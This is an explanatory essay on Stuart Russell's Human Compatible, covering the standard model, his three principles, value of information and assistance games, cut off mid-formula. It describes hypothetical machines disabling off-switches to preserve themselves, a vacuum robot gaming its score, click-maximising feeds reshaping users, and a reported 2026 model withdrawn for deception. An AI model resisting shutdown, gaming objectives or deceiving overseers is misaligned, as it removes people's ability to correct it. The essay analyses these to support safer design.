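# Stuart Russell's Human Compatible and the discussion of value alignment outside information systems research

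## What problem was Russell trying to solve?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that his own field was designing machines the wrong way. Researchers give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it, but people cannot write down everything they want, and a capable machine with an incomplete objective can do great harm. Russell proposed machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The wider task of making a machine's behaviour serve what people want or value is called value alignment.

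### Agents, objectives and preferences

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell applies the term to people, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats, and notes that an agent need not act on somebody else's behalf. A self-driving taxi, for example, perceives through cameras and satellite positioning, and acts through the steering, accelerator and brakes. Its objective is what it has to achieve, such as getting a passenger to the airport.

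Engineers usually turn an objective into numbers. A reward function scores each step of a task. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell writes it as R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward for moving from state s to state s′ by taking action a. The taxi might lose one point for every minute on the road and gain 100 on arrival. Utility, written U(s), measures how good it is to be in a state, including everything likely to follow from it. If the taxi is ten minutes from the terminal on a clear road, its state is worth about 90 points. The state is worth less if the taxi is at the same spot behind an accident, although the reward for that minute is the same.

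Preferences, in Russell's technical sense, cover much more than this. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes them as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", which are gambles where each prize is an entire way the future could go. He gave an example on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). A passenger has asked to go to the airport when the hospital calls to say that a car has hit her child. She no longer wants to go to the airport, but her ranking of futures hasn't changed, since she would always have put the child before the flight. Her request expressed a small part of that ranking and made sense only in the circumstances in which she made it.

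### The standard model

Russell uses "the standard model" to mean the usual way of building AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. The idea behind it is much older than computers. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people should maximise the expected value of an outcome, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, acts as if maximising expected utility. The founders of AI adopted this idea as their definition of intelligence, so a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives.

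Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, shows the model at its barest. The machine looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Whatever people care about has to be in the rewards already, because no other part of the formula can represent it.

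Several neighbouring fields also apply their methods to a function that someone has chosen beforehand. Control theorists minimise a cost function, which measures how far a system departs from ideal behaviour. Operations researchers, who study problems such as scheduling and logistics, maximise a sum of rewards. Statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of firms. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that all these disciplines "have the same bug". The nearest thing to an exception he could think of was the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to get useful work out of an employee who would rather be at home watching football.

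In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions, and began using probability theory to handle the uncertainty. Russell is puzzled that they still assumed it knows the objective. That assumption is harmless for a puzzle or a board game, but it is plainly false when a machine recommends a medical treatment, because nobody can say at the outset what the patient, the relatives and the insurer each prefer.

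### What goes wrong outside the laboratory

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly that, and his food turned to gold too. Russell puts the story under the heading "value misalignment" on one of his lecture slides. The story is important because the wish itself was wrong, and nothing malfunctioned in granting it.

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook by Russell and Norvig, gives a more mundane example. A designer scores a vacuum-cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can then maximize its score by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor. The chapter recommends scoring the state of the floor instead, with a point for each clean square at each moment and perhaps a penalty for electricity and noise. This removes the incentive to dump dirt, but the designer may still have made a choice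 without noticing it. A robot that does a mediocre job all day can earn the same score as one that cleans energetically between long breaks, and the owner may care a good deal which one they have.

Russell gave the general reason in a short essay of November 2014. When an objective depends on only some features of the world, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, because it can trade any amount of them for a slight improvement in the ones that count. A taxi programmed to minimise only travel time, for example, would subject its passenger to any amount of nausea, or pedestrians to any amount of danger, to save a second. A stronger optimiser finds more of these trades, which is why Russell could write "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" on a slide about the standard model.

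Russell accepts that switching the machine off, correcting the objective and starting again has worked so far. He thinks this will stop working once the machine can plan better than the people correcting it, because correcting it would then be something like a chess match, which the people would lose.

### Feeds that maximise clicks

Russell's favourite present-day example is the social media feed. Platforms earn money from clicks, so their engineers give the ranking algorithm the objective of getting them. The algorithm can do this by learning what a user likes, or by gradually changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell claims that people at the extremes of a political spectrum are more predictable, and that the algorithms have learned this and therefore push users towards the extremes, turning them into "predictable clickers".

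Russell makes two claims here. The first is an argument about objectives, that an algorithm scored only on clicks over the long run has no reason to leave a user's opinions alone. That seems right, provided that the algorithm does optimise over the long run and that its choices affect people. An algorithm that only predicts the next click gains nothing by changing the user. The second is a factual claim, that real feeds have made people more extreme. Russell put it firmly on the podcast, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. The evidence fits the cautious version better.

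Much of that evidence concerns affective polarisation, meaning warmth towards one's own political side and dislike of the other. Researchers working with Meta altered users' Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts did not reduce polarised attitudes, and a return to chronological order had no effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down the feed on X. After ten days, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other had narrowed by about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale.

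The largest and longest test of alternative rankings came from Russell's research centre and other institutions. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives moved up posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, equal to roughly two and a half years of the long-run American increase. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side.

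Feed ranking can shift political feeling slightly, though several large experiments detected no shift. The true effect may be larger than these studies suggest. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only in desktop browsers, and they expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because it would also change what people choose to post. Their figures for time spent fit poorly with a simple reading of Russell, though. Under the new rankings, use of Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but use of X rose by about 20 seconds a day, so a less divisive feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform.

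These field experiments change a feed and then question its readers, but they do not test the mechanism Russell described, in which the algorithm learns to alter its users because altered users are more predictable. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that was both personalized and responsive to engagement polarized its audience further and increased the consumption of extreme material. Such a feedback loop can produce a result similar to the one Russell described without the algorithm learning to manipulate anyone. It would still be a case of the wrong objective, which is the part of Russell's example that matters most to his argument.

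### Why a machine would resist being stopped

Russell sums up the most alarming consequence of a fixed objective with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." It appears in the slides of the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017). Suppose a robot's one objective is to fetch the coffee, and it can work out the consequences of its actions. If somebody switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives. A plan that begins with disabling the off-switch is therefore more likely to succeed than the same plan with the switch working. Because the objective includes only coffee, it gives the robot no reason to leave the switch working, so the robot picks the plan that disables it.

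The machine would preserve itself without any fear of death or instinct for survival. Russell credits the observation to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any kind of intelligent system will tend to preserve itself. Engineers can't solve the problem by leaving self-preservation out of the machine, as is commonly suggested, because they never put it in. The same reasoning applies to money, energy and computing power, which a machine has reason to acquire because they improve its odds of success at nearly any task.

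The argument holds only if the machine can represent its own shutdown, can prevent it, and has an objective that leaves out whatever people would lose if the machine stayed on. A chess program does not meet the first two conditions, which is why Russell speaks of a "sufficiently capable" machine. Some critics think that capability itself would remove the danger. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, responding to the book in the *New York Times*, argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, so a machine clever enough to outwit people would also have the judgment not to.

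Russell had in effect answered this in 2015, when he wrote on the website Edge that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". However accurate a machine's picture of the world, including what people want, the machine uses it to pursue the objective it has. It can therefore understand people without serving them. Whether a particular machine would do so depends on how its makers built it.

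### From Turing to the book

Alan Turing raised the worry in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, where he said that thinking machines would probably outstrip human powers before long and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" to keep them subservient, which is the safeguard that the coffee argument undermines. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came closer to Russell's diagnosis in 1960, when he wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

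Russell came to this view slowly. The first edition of his textbook, in the mid-1990s, had a section asking what would happen if AI succeeded, but by his own account it was equivocal. He came to think only around 2013 that the field had been thinking about its task in the wrong way. He said so in his November 2014 essay and again in a public lecture in Cambridge, where he called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" (reported in Krakovna, 2015, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*). In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The same year, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with three colleagues, formally defined value alignment as a game between a human and a robot.

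It is less clear who first used the phrase. Shapiro and Schachter (2002) used it in the title of *User-agent value alignment*, where they asked how a user could trust an artificial agent that does not see a problem in the user's terms. The current usage spread from Russell's 2014 essay, according to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recalled in a comment on the term's origin that Russell had suggested "alignment" to the institute that year. But a contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* asked Russell in person, and he said that he had not coined the name. He probably popularised a phrase that was already in use.

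The phrase can also mislead because Russell does not want machines to copy human values. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, but should not start wanting it itself. He also does not think anyone could install the correct values in advance, because people do not fully know their own. Russell has never tasted durian, for example, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he does not know whether he would like it.

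*Human Compatible* came out on 8 October 2019. Its first three chapters cover human and machine intelligence and how AI might progress. The next three discuss the dangers, including autonomous weapons and the manipulation of opinion, and the arguments of those who dismiss the risk. The last four set out Russell's own proposal and its difficulties, and appendices explain the technical background. Russell wrote the book to persuade AI researchers to give up the standard model, and to persuade the general public, including people interested in policy, to see AI as a set of technologies with a particular flaw instead of as "magic juice" for start-ups.

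Russell would rather change what AI researchers build than stop their research, because he thinks a halt would be very hard to bring about and the potential benefits are large. In *If We Succeed*, he estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living by rich-country measures, a gain with a present value of $13.5 quadrillion. He looks for help from psychology, economics and moral philosophy because those disciplines have long studied what people want and how to act on behalf of more than one person at a time.

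Russell lists the fields that share the standard model and the fields whose help he wants, and information systems research is on neither list. The discipline studies how organisations and people build, use and manage computing systems. In a typical study, researchers might examine why the nurses in one hospital use a new patient-record system as its designers intended, while those in another keep their real notes on paper.

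## What do the three principles say?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell puts his alternative to the standard model into three principles:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." It has no goals of its own, not even staying in operation.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Its designers give it a range of possible preferences, with a probability for each, instead of a finished objective.
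3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." The machine improves its estimate by observing what people do, which includes what they say and write.

The principles are advice to the people who design AI systems. A designer who follows them builds the uncertainty and the learning into how the machine chooses its actions. Russell did not mean them as laws for machines to obey, and he calls the parallel with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics a coincidence. A machine given the three sentences as an instruction would still have to work out what they meant. Russell notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the same point in 2004, when he warned against programming a short list of great moral principles into a machine.

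### An objective that belongs to people

Russell uses a thought experiment to show how broadly he means "preferences". A person watches two films, each showing a life they might lead, in enough detail to feel like living it. The person can then say which life they prefer, or that they don't mind which. The machine's task is to help each person towards the futures they would choose, not to replace their preferences with better ones.

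A machine built this way places no value on its own survival. It might still protect itself because a broken robot can't help anyone, its owner would have to pay for repairs, or the sight of a damaged robot might upset passersby. These reasons all depend on what people want, so they no longer apply when people would be better off without the machine. Asimov's third law, by contrast, requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell thinks that any built-in preference for self-preservation, however small, would give the machine an incentive that people do not share.

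Russell writes in a note that if someone would rather go without a thing than get it with a machine's help, the machine should not help. For example, a walker who wants to reach a summit may prefer failing on foot to arriving by helicopter.

The wording also leaves out animals, except through the people who care about them. Russell argues that giving every living animal equal weight would be catastrophic for humans, because Antarctic krill alone outnumber them fifty thousand to one. That is a good argument against equal weight, but not against giving animals somewhat more weight than people now do. Russell objects to this smaller change because it would mean building machines that give animals more weight than humans do, which he finds hard to defend. He expects animals to benefit somewhat anyway if machines help people think further ahead.

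Russell postpones two difficulties by assuming that people have reasonably stable preferences and that a machine should treat everyone equally when their preferences conflict.

### Uncertainty about the objective

If a machine takes its objective to be complete and correct, nothing a person does will count as evidence that the objective is wrong. People may jump up and down and shout that the machine is about to destroy the world, but that won't change a plan it has already found to be the best. A machine that is unsure of the objective would treat the same shouting as evidence that the plan is bad.

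Russell gives the example of a robot looking after hungry children while their parent works late. The refrigerator is empty, and the robot notices the cat. It knows the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. If its only objective is to feed the children, it cooks the cat. But if it knows that the family may care about things nobody has mentioned, it has a reason to phone the parent first.

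Russell wants the machine to become less uncertain than it is "initially", since a machine that knew nothing about people's preferences would be useless to them. The machine can become confident about many ordinary matters and still be unsure about unfamiliar ones.

### Behaviour as evidence

A machine cannot observe preferences directly, so Russell connects them to choices, which it can observe. He thinks it is probably meaningless to say that a person has a preference if it would make no difference to any choice they have made or would make in any imaginable situation. The designer's own theory of what is good for people therefore cannot be the final authority.

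Russell defines behaviour broadly. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he included everything people have written, filmed or broadcast, and even not answering a question, which may mean the person dislikes being asked. In the book he adds Sumerian records of copper ingots traded for barley, and the arrangement of an ordinary house. People put vases in the middle of a table, for example, because they don't want them to fall off. Little of this evidence is straightforward, since the written record includes propaganda and fiction, and people may be lying or mistaken.

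Instructions are also evidence of what people want. Someone who asks for coffee would, on the whole, rather have coffee than not, but they have not asked the machine to empty their bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the book in his *Alignment Newsletter* while a graduate student at Russell's centre, added that people choose their requests based on what they believe. Someone who asks for coffee presumably thinks there is a reasonably priced one nearby. If there isn't, the machine should go back and ask what they would like instead.

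The three principles require the machine to infer people's preferences from their actions, even though people make mistakes and act on false beliefs. Whether a machine can do this reliably is a separate problem, and probably the hardest one the principles raise.

### Why a machine cannot simply average its uncertainty away

Russell's emphasis on uncertainty matters if the machine may get more evidence about what people want. An obvious objection is that a designer could average over the possible preferences once, as decision theorists have long done with uncertainty, and give the machine the result as a fixed objective, as in the standard model. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell agrees that this works if the machine will never learn anything more about people's preferences, but it fails otherwise.

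Let θ stand for one possible set of human preferences, P(θ) for the probability that the machine gives it, and U(a, θ) for how good action a would be if those were the true preferences. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(θ) U(a, θ)

where Σ means adding up over all the possibilities. If nothing can ever change the probabilities, this is a single fixed number for each action. A machine whose designers had given it those numbers as its objective would make exactly the same choices as the uncertain machine.

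Suppose a robot is clearing a shelf and finds a box of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 points to the owner, and a 20% chance that they are keepsakes, in which case throwing them out is worth −30 points. Leaving them where they are is worth 0 points either way, and interrupting the owner with a question subtracts 1 point.

| Robot's choice | If the papers are rubbish (80%) | If they are keepsakes (20%) | Average |
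|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | +10 | −30 | +2 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do what the owner wants | +9 | −1 | +7 |

If the robot can never reach the owner and no other clue will turn up, it can choose only between the options in the top two rows. It throws the papers out, for an average gain of 2 points, with a one-in-five chance of destroying something precious. If it can ask the owner, asking brings an average gain of 7 points.

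Now suppose that the designer had done the averaging in advance and told the robot that throwing out old papers is worth 2 points. The robot would not ask, even with the owner standing beside it. Throwing out the papers would earn it 2 points whatever the owner replied, so asking would only reduce its score to 1. The designer calculated the average correctly but made the mistake of fixing it before the owner had a chance to speak.

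The general rule is

Σ P(e) max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

where e is a piece of evidence, such as an answer, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of an action once the machine has taken that evidence into account. On the left, the machine receives the evidence and then picks its best action. On the right, it has to pick one action for every case. The left side can never be smaller, because the machine could always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway. Economists call the difference the value of information. For the box of papers it is 6 points, the gap between 8 for a free answer and 2 for acting blind, so asking pays as long as the interruption costs less than that.

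The same arithmetic can favor waiting. If the owner will be back tomorrow and the day's delay loses 1 point, leaving the papers alone and asking later is worth 6 points, compared with 2 for throwing them out now. Leaving them was worth nothing when the robot could never get an answer. A machine that expects to learn more has more reason to choose actions that people can undo, because it can still use what it learns. Russell calls the resulting behavior "minimally invasive", meaning that the machine generally avoids changing features of the world whose value to people it does not know.

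A machine built this way would not have to ask about everything. If the chance that the papers are keepsakes were only 1%, throwing them out would be worth 9.6 points and asking 8.9, so the robot would throw them out without asking. The owner's answers don't have to be perfect either. If the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking in the original example is still worth 5.6 points. The robot also never finds out how fond the owner is of the keepsakes. It only has to learn enough to choose correctly between keeping the papers and throwing them away.

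Russell describes his model as "strictly more general" than the standard one. If a designer could write down the whole objective correctly, the machine would give that objective a probability of 1, and his model would reduce to the standard one. In Russell's model, the machine continues to receive information from people about their preferences while it runs, whereas the standard model has no place for that information once the designer has finished.

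Russell concedes in a note that, formally, the new machine also has a fixed objective, which is to satisfy human preferences, whatever they turn out to be. Being unsure what one likes is mathematically the same as being sure that one likes "likable" things but unsure which things those are. The economist John Harsanyi used this device in the 1960s to analyse games in which the players do not know one another's aims. What is new is therefore the use of people's behaviour as evidence about the objective, rather than the mathematics of uncertainty. A designer can easily fail to provide for such evidence, as the instruction about old papers shows.

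Yudkowsky raised a more serious difficulty, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that keeps learning may eventually have nothing more to learn. It will then maximise the average over the remaining possibilities, as a machine with a fixed objective would, and have no further reason to consult anybody. Shah replied that this is a problem only if the machine's beliefs are wrong by then. If they are right, it already knows that people don't like being killed, and maximising the average should turn out well.

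The outcome then depends on whether the possibilities the machine considered include the truth. Russell answers that the machine should never give any possibility a probability of exactly zero. Shah describes how it might begin with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain their behaviour badly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might require too much computation. The averaging argument gives a machine a good reason to ask while it is uncertain, but doesn't guarantee that it will stay uncertain until it finds the right answer.

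### What Russell is not proposing

Critics often ask Russell whose values he intends to put into the machines. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, recounts an exchange with him on this question. Gardels had argued that there is no single set of values for AI to conform to, because people do not agree on one conception of the good life. Russell replied that he knew of nobody in the field who believed there was one. He wants designers to avoid putting in values at all, because they are so hard to get exactly right and mistakes may be catastrophic. He wants a machine to learn what each person prefers, with a separate model for everybody on Earth if necessary. He doesn't think this is too much to ask of future systems, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote *Human Compatible*.

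He also told Gardels that a machine could add up everyone's utilities and still respect their differences. A decision that affected only people in China would reflect their preferences, and one that affected only Americans would reflect theirs. This answers the charge that Russell would build his own preferences into the machine. The design still involves a value judgement, because somebody has to decide that adding up utilities is the right way to settle a conflict between people.

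The word "value" causes some of the confusion. In ordinary speech, people's values are the principles that help them resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell means the technical sense, and he wrote his principles in terms of preferences to avoid the moral overtones. He is not trying to build a machine that can solve trolley problems, in which someone must choose whether to kill one person to save several. Nor does he consider the survival of the human race a dilemma. Real dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, and a machine could settle most of them wrongly without endangering humanity.

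A machine that learns people's preferences need not come to share them, though earlier work gave some grounds for thinking it would. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward that person appears to be pursuing. In the simplest version, it then pursues that reward itself. This suits a program that watches an expert fly a model helicopter and has to fly one too. It makes no sense for a robot that watches its owner make coffee, because the robot should not try to get coffee for itself. Russell says this is easy to fix by having the robot attribute the preference to its owner.

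People also worry that machines will learn bad behaviour from bad people. Russell answers that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. He imagines an official who takes bribes for building permits because his salary will not pay for his children to go to university. A machine that observed him would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, rather than learning to take bribes itself, and it would look for ways to help that did not harm anyone else.

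This answer is sound for a machine that follows all three principles, because such a machine uses the bribe only as evidence and considers the people whom bribery hurts. It does not apply to a system trained only to reproduce what people do. Even a machine that follows the principles has to identify the right motive, since the same bribe could come from greed. Russell admits that some cases are harder, particularly those involving people who actively want others to suffer, and says that machines may have to treat these people's preferences differently.

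### Does Russell still believe in alignment?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks it has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run on its own.

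On the technical question, Russell was repeating what he had said for years, although the headline could suggest that he has given up on his own proposal. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, quotes his earlier warning that a machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned" with human values, which are "very difficult to pin down". In 2019, he expected a machine's predictions of people's preferences to remain "highly uncertain and incomplete". His second principle would be unnecessary if a designer could perfectly match a machine's utility function to human values.

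Russell called "provably beneficial" an aspiration. He hoped researchers would eventually prove that a machine's behaviour was very likely to be almost as valuable to people as the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could manage. Even with such a proof, the machine could still sometimes misunderstand people.

Russell's attitude to the word "alignment" has changed more than his theory. In *Human Compatible* he had already replaced "values" with "preferences" in his principles, but he still described the Midas story as "a failure of value alignment" and looked forward to systems that would "gradually align themselves" with their users. "Gradually" already implied the continuing process he insisted on in 2026. His regret about the word is understandable, since "aligned" sounds like a finished state, and a developer who believed a system had reached it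 might see no reason to keep the system open to correction.

Russell's view of regulation seems to have moved further. In 2019 he wrote that general regulation of AI would make sense only once researchers could design systems that were, as far as possible, provably safe. He wanted some controls sooner, and that August he co-wrote an article in *Wired* titled "AI algorithms need FDA-style drug trials". By October 2026, according to InternetUA, he wanted governments to require a certificate for every model before it goes on the market, as they do for passenger aircraft, and he preferred this to a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow development.

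## How can a machine help someone whose goals it does not know?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task when only the person knows what counts as success. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell defined it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose title was the game's original name. The game formalizes Russell's three principles so that researchers can prove theorems and write algorithms based on them.

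Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the people it learns from do a task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. But making one cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first cups were bad. Unlike IRL, an assistance game allows for this kind of teaching, because the human and the robot both act, and both benefit when the robot understands the task.

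### The parts of the game

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a kitchen as their example. A human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and cannot tell the robot which. The game has these parts:

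- S is the set of states, meaning everything about the world that both players can see. Here it is how much of each ingredient they have prepared.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. Each can prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions. In the kitchen the outcome is certain, but in other games it need not be.
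- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, stays the same throughout the game, and only the human sees it. Here it is "sandwich" or "soup".
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, and both players receive the same amount. They get 1 if they make the meal the human wants and 0 otherwise.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, the probability of each starting state and parameter before anybody acts. Both players know it. The robot might begin by giving each meal a 50% chance.
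- γ is the discount on later rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and then observe each other's actions. The robot may base its choices on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which would often reveal θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

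The human teaches and the robot learns, without any rule requiring it, because they share a reward and the robot can earn more of it once it knows θ. In 2014 Alan Fern and colleagues studied a similar problem with a hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings, so they could not represent a person's reasons for teaching. Unlike the employee in the principal–agent problem, the robot has no desires of its own, so it can go wrong only by not knowing what the human wants.

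### Why the robot needs to remember only its belief

Problems with two players who know different things are among the hardest in planning. The robot's best action depends on what the human wants, which it has to guess from her actions. Her best action depends on how the robot will interpret it. The known methods for the general class of such cooperative games take doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

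Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because the only private information is θ, which the human sees once at the start. Their proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to what she alone knows.

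The coordinator is a single agent facing a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values, where |S| and |Θ| are the sizes of the two sets. In the general problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had observed so far.

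It follows that the players have a best pair of policies that depend only on the current state, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ. The belief, written b(θ), is the probability the robot currently gives to each parameter. The robot can therefore throw away its record of the game and keep one number for each possible goal, which it updates with Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, θ) × old b(θ)

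The middle term is the probability that the human would take the action she took if θ were what she wanted. If the robot initially considers soup and a sandwich equally likely, and people prepare tomatoes nine times in ten when they want soup but one time in ten when they want a sandwich, then seeing her prepare tomatoes raises the robot's probability for soup from 50% to 90%. Everything the robot learns depends on this model of the human, so a wrong model will mislead it.

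The theorem removes an exponential factor from the computation, but the remaining computation is still hard because the coordinator has to choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules for the human. With four actions, there are 16 rules for two meals and 4,096 for six. The coordinator can combine each rule with any of the robot's actions.

The coordinator is also a fiction, because the theorem finds the best the two players could do if they had agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such agreement "clearly infeasible in reality". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for blue works as well as pressing red for red, provided that both players follow the same convention. People usually settle on the obvious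 convention, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer it.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game to show why an expert can be a bad teacher. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

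The robot will get no more evidence after the human's turn, so it does best to act as if θ equals the average of its belief. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. The robot therefore makes only paperclips if that average is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. An expert working alone would make two paperclips. If the robot assumes it is watching such an expert, it learns only that θ is between 0.5 and 1. It takes the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

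| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.20 on the robot's. The robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong but leads it to the right choice.

We can find when signalling is worthwhile by comparing the totals for any θ. Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. Two paperclips are therefore better only if 92θ > 51, so θ must be above 51/92, or about 0.554. Similarly, two staples are better only if 92(1 − θ) > 51, so θ must be below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between those values, she should make one of each.

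The robot now has to reinterpret the human's choice, because the human is no longer acting as an isolated expert. If the human chooses one of each, the robot can infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of 0.5. If the human chooses two paperclips, it can infer that θ lies between 51/92 and 1, with an average of about 0.78. The robot's best replies are the same as before, so neither player has a reason to change again. The two policies form an equilibrium, meaning that each is the best reply to the other.

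The best demonstration is therefore one chosen to teach the robot, even where it falls short of expert performance. If a robot assumes that its teacher is an expert acting alone, the teacher does better by breaking that assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break it. In the example, the average gain from teaching is small because most values of θ are far from 0.5. Expert demonstrations earn an average of 69, and demonstrations chosen to teach earn about 69.27. But a robot that knew θ exactly would earn only about 69.28, so a single well-chosen action gives the robot nearly all the information it can use.

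### From a grid to a kitchen

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on a simulated robot moving around a grid. How much each area of the grid was worth depended on how close it was to certain points. The robot knew where these points were but not what they were worth. A simulated human first steered the robot while it learned. The robot then started from a random place and had to earn as much as it could on its own.

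The expert demonstrator headed for the most valuable spot and stayed there. The teacher chose a path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

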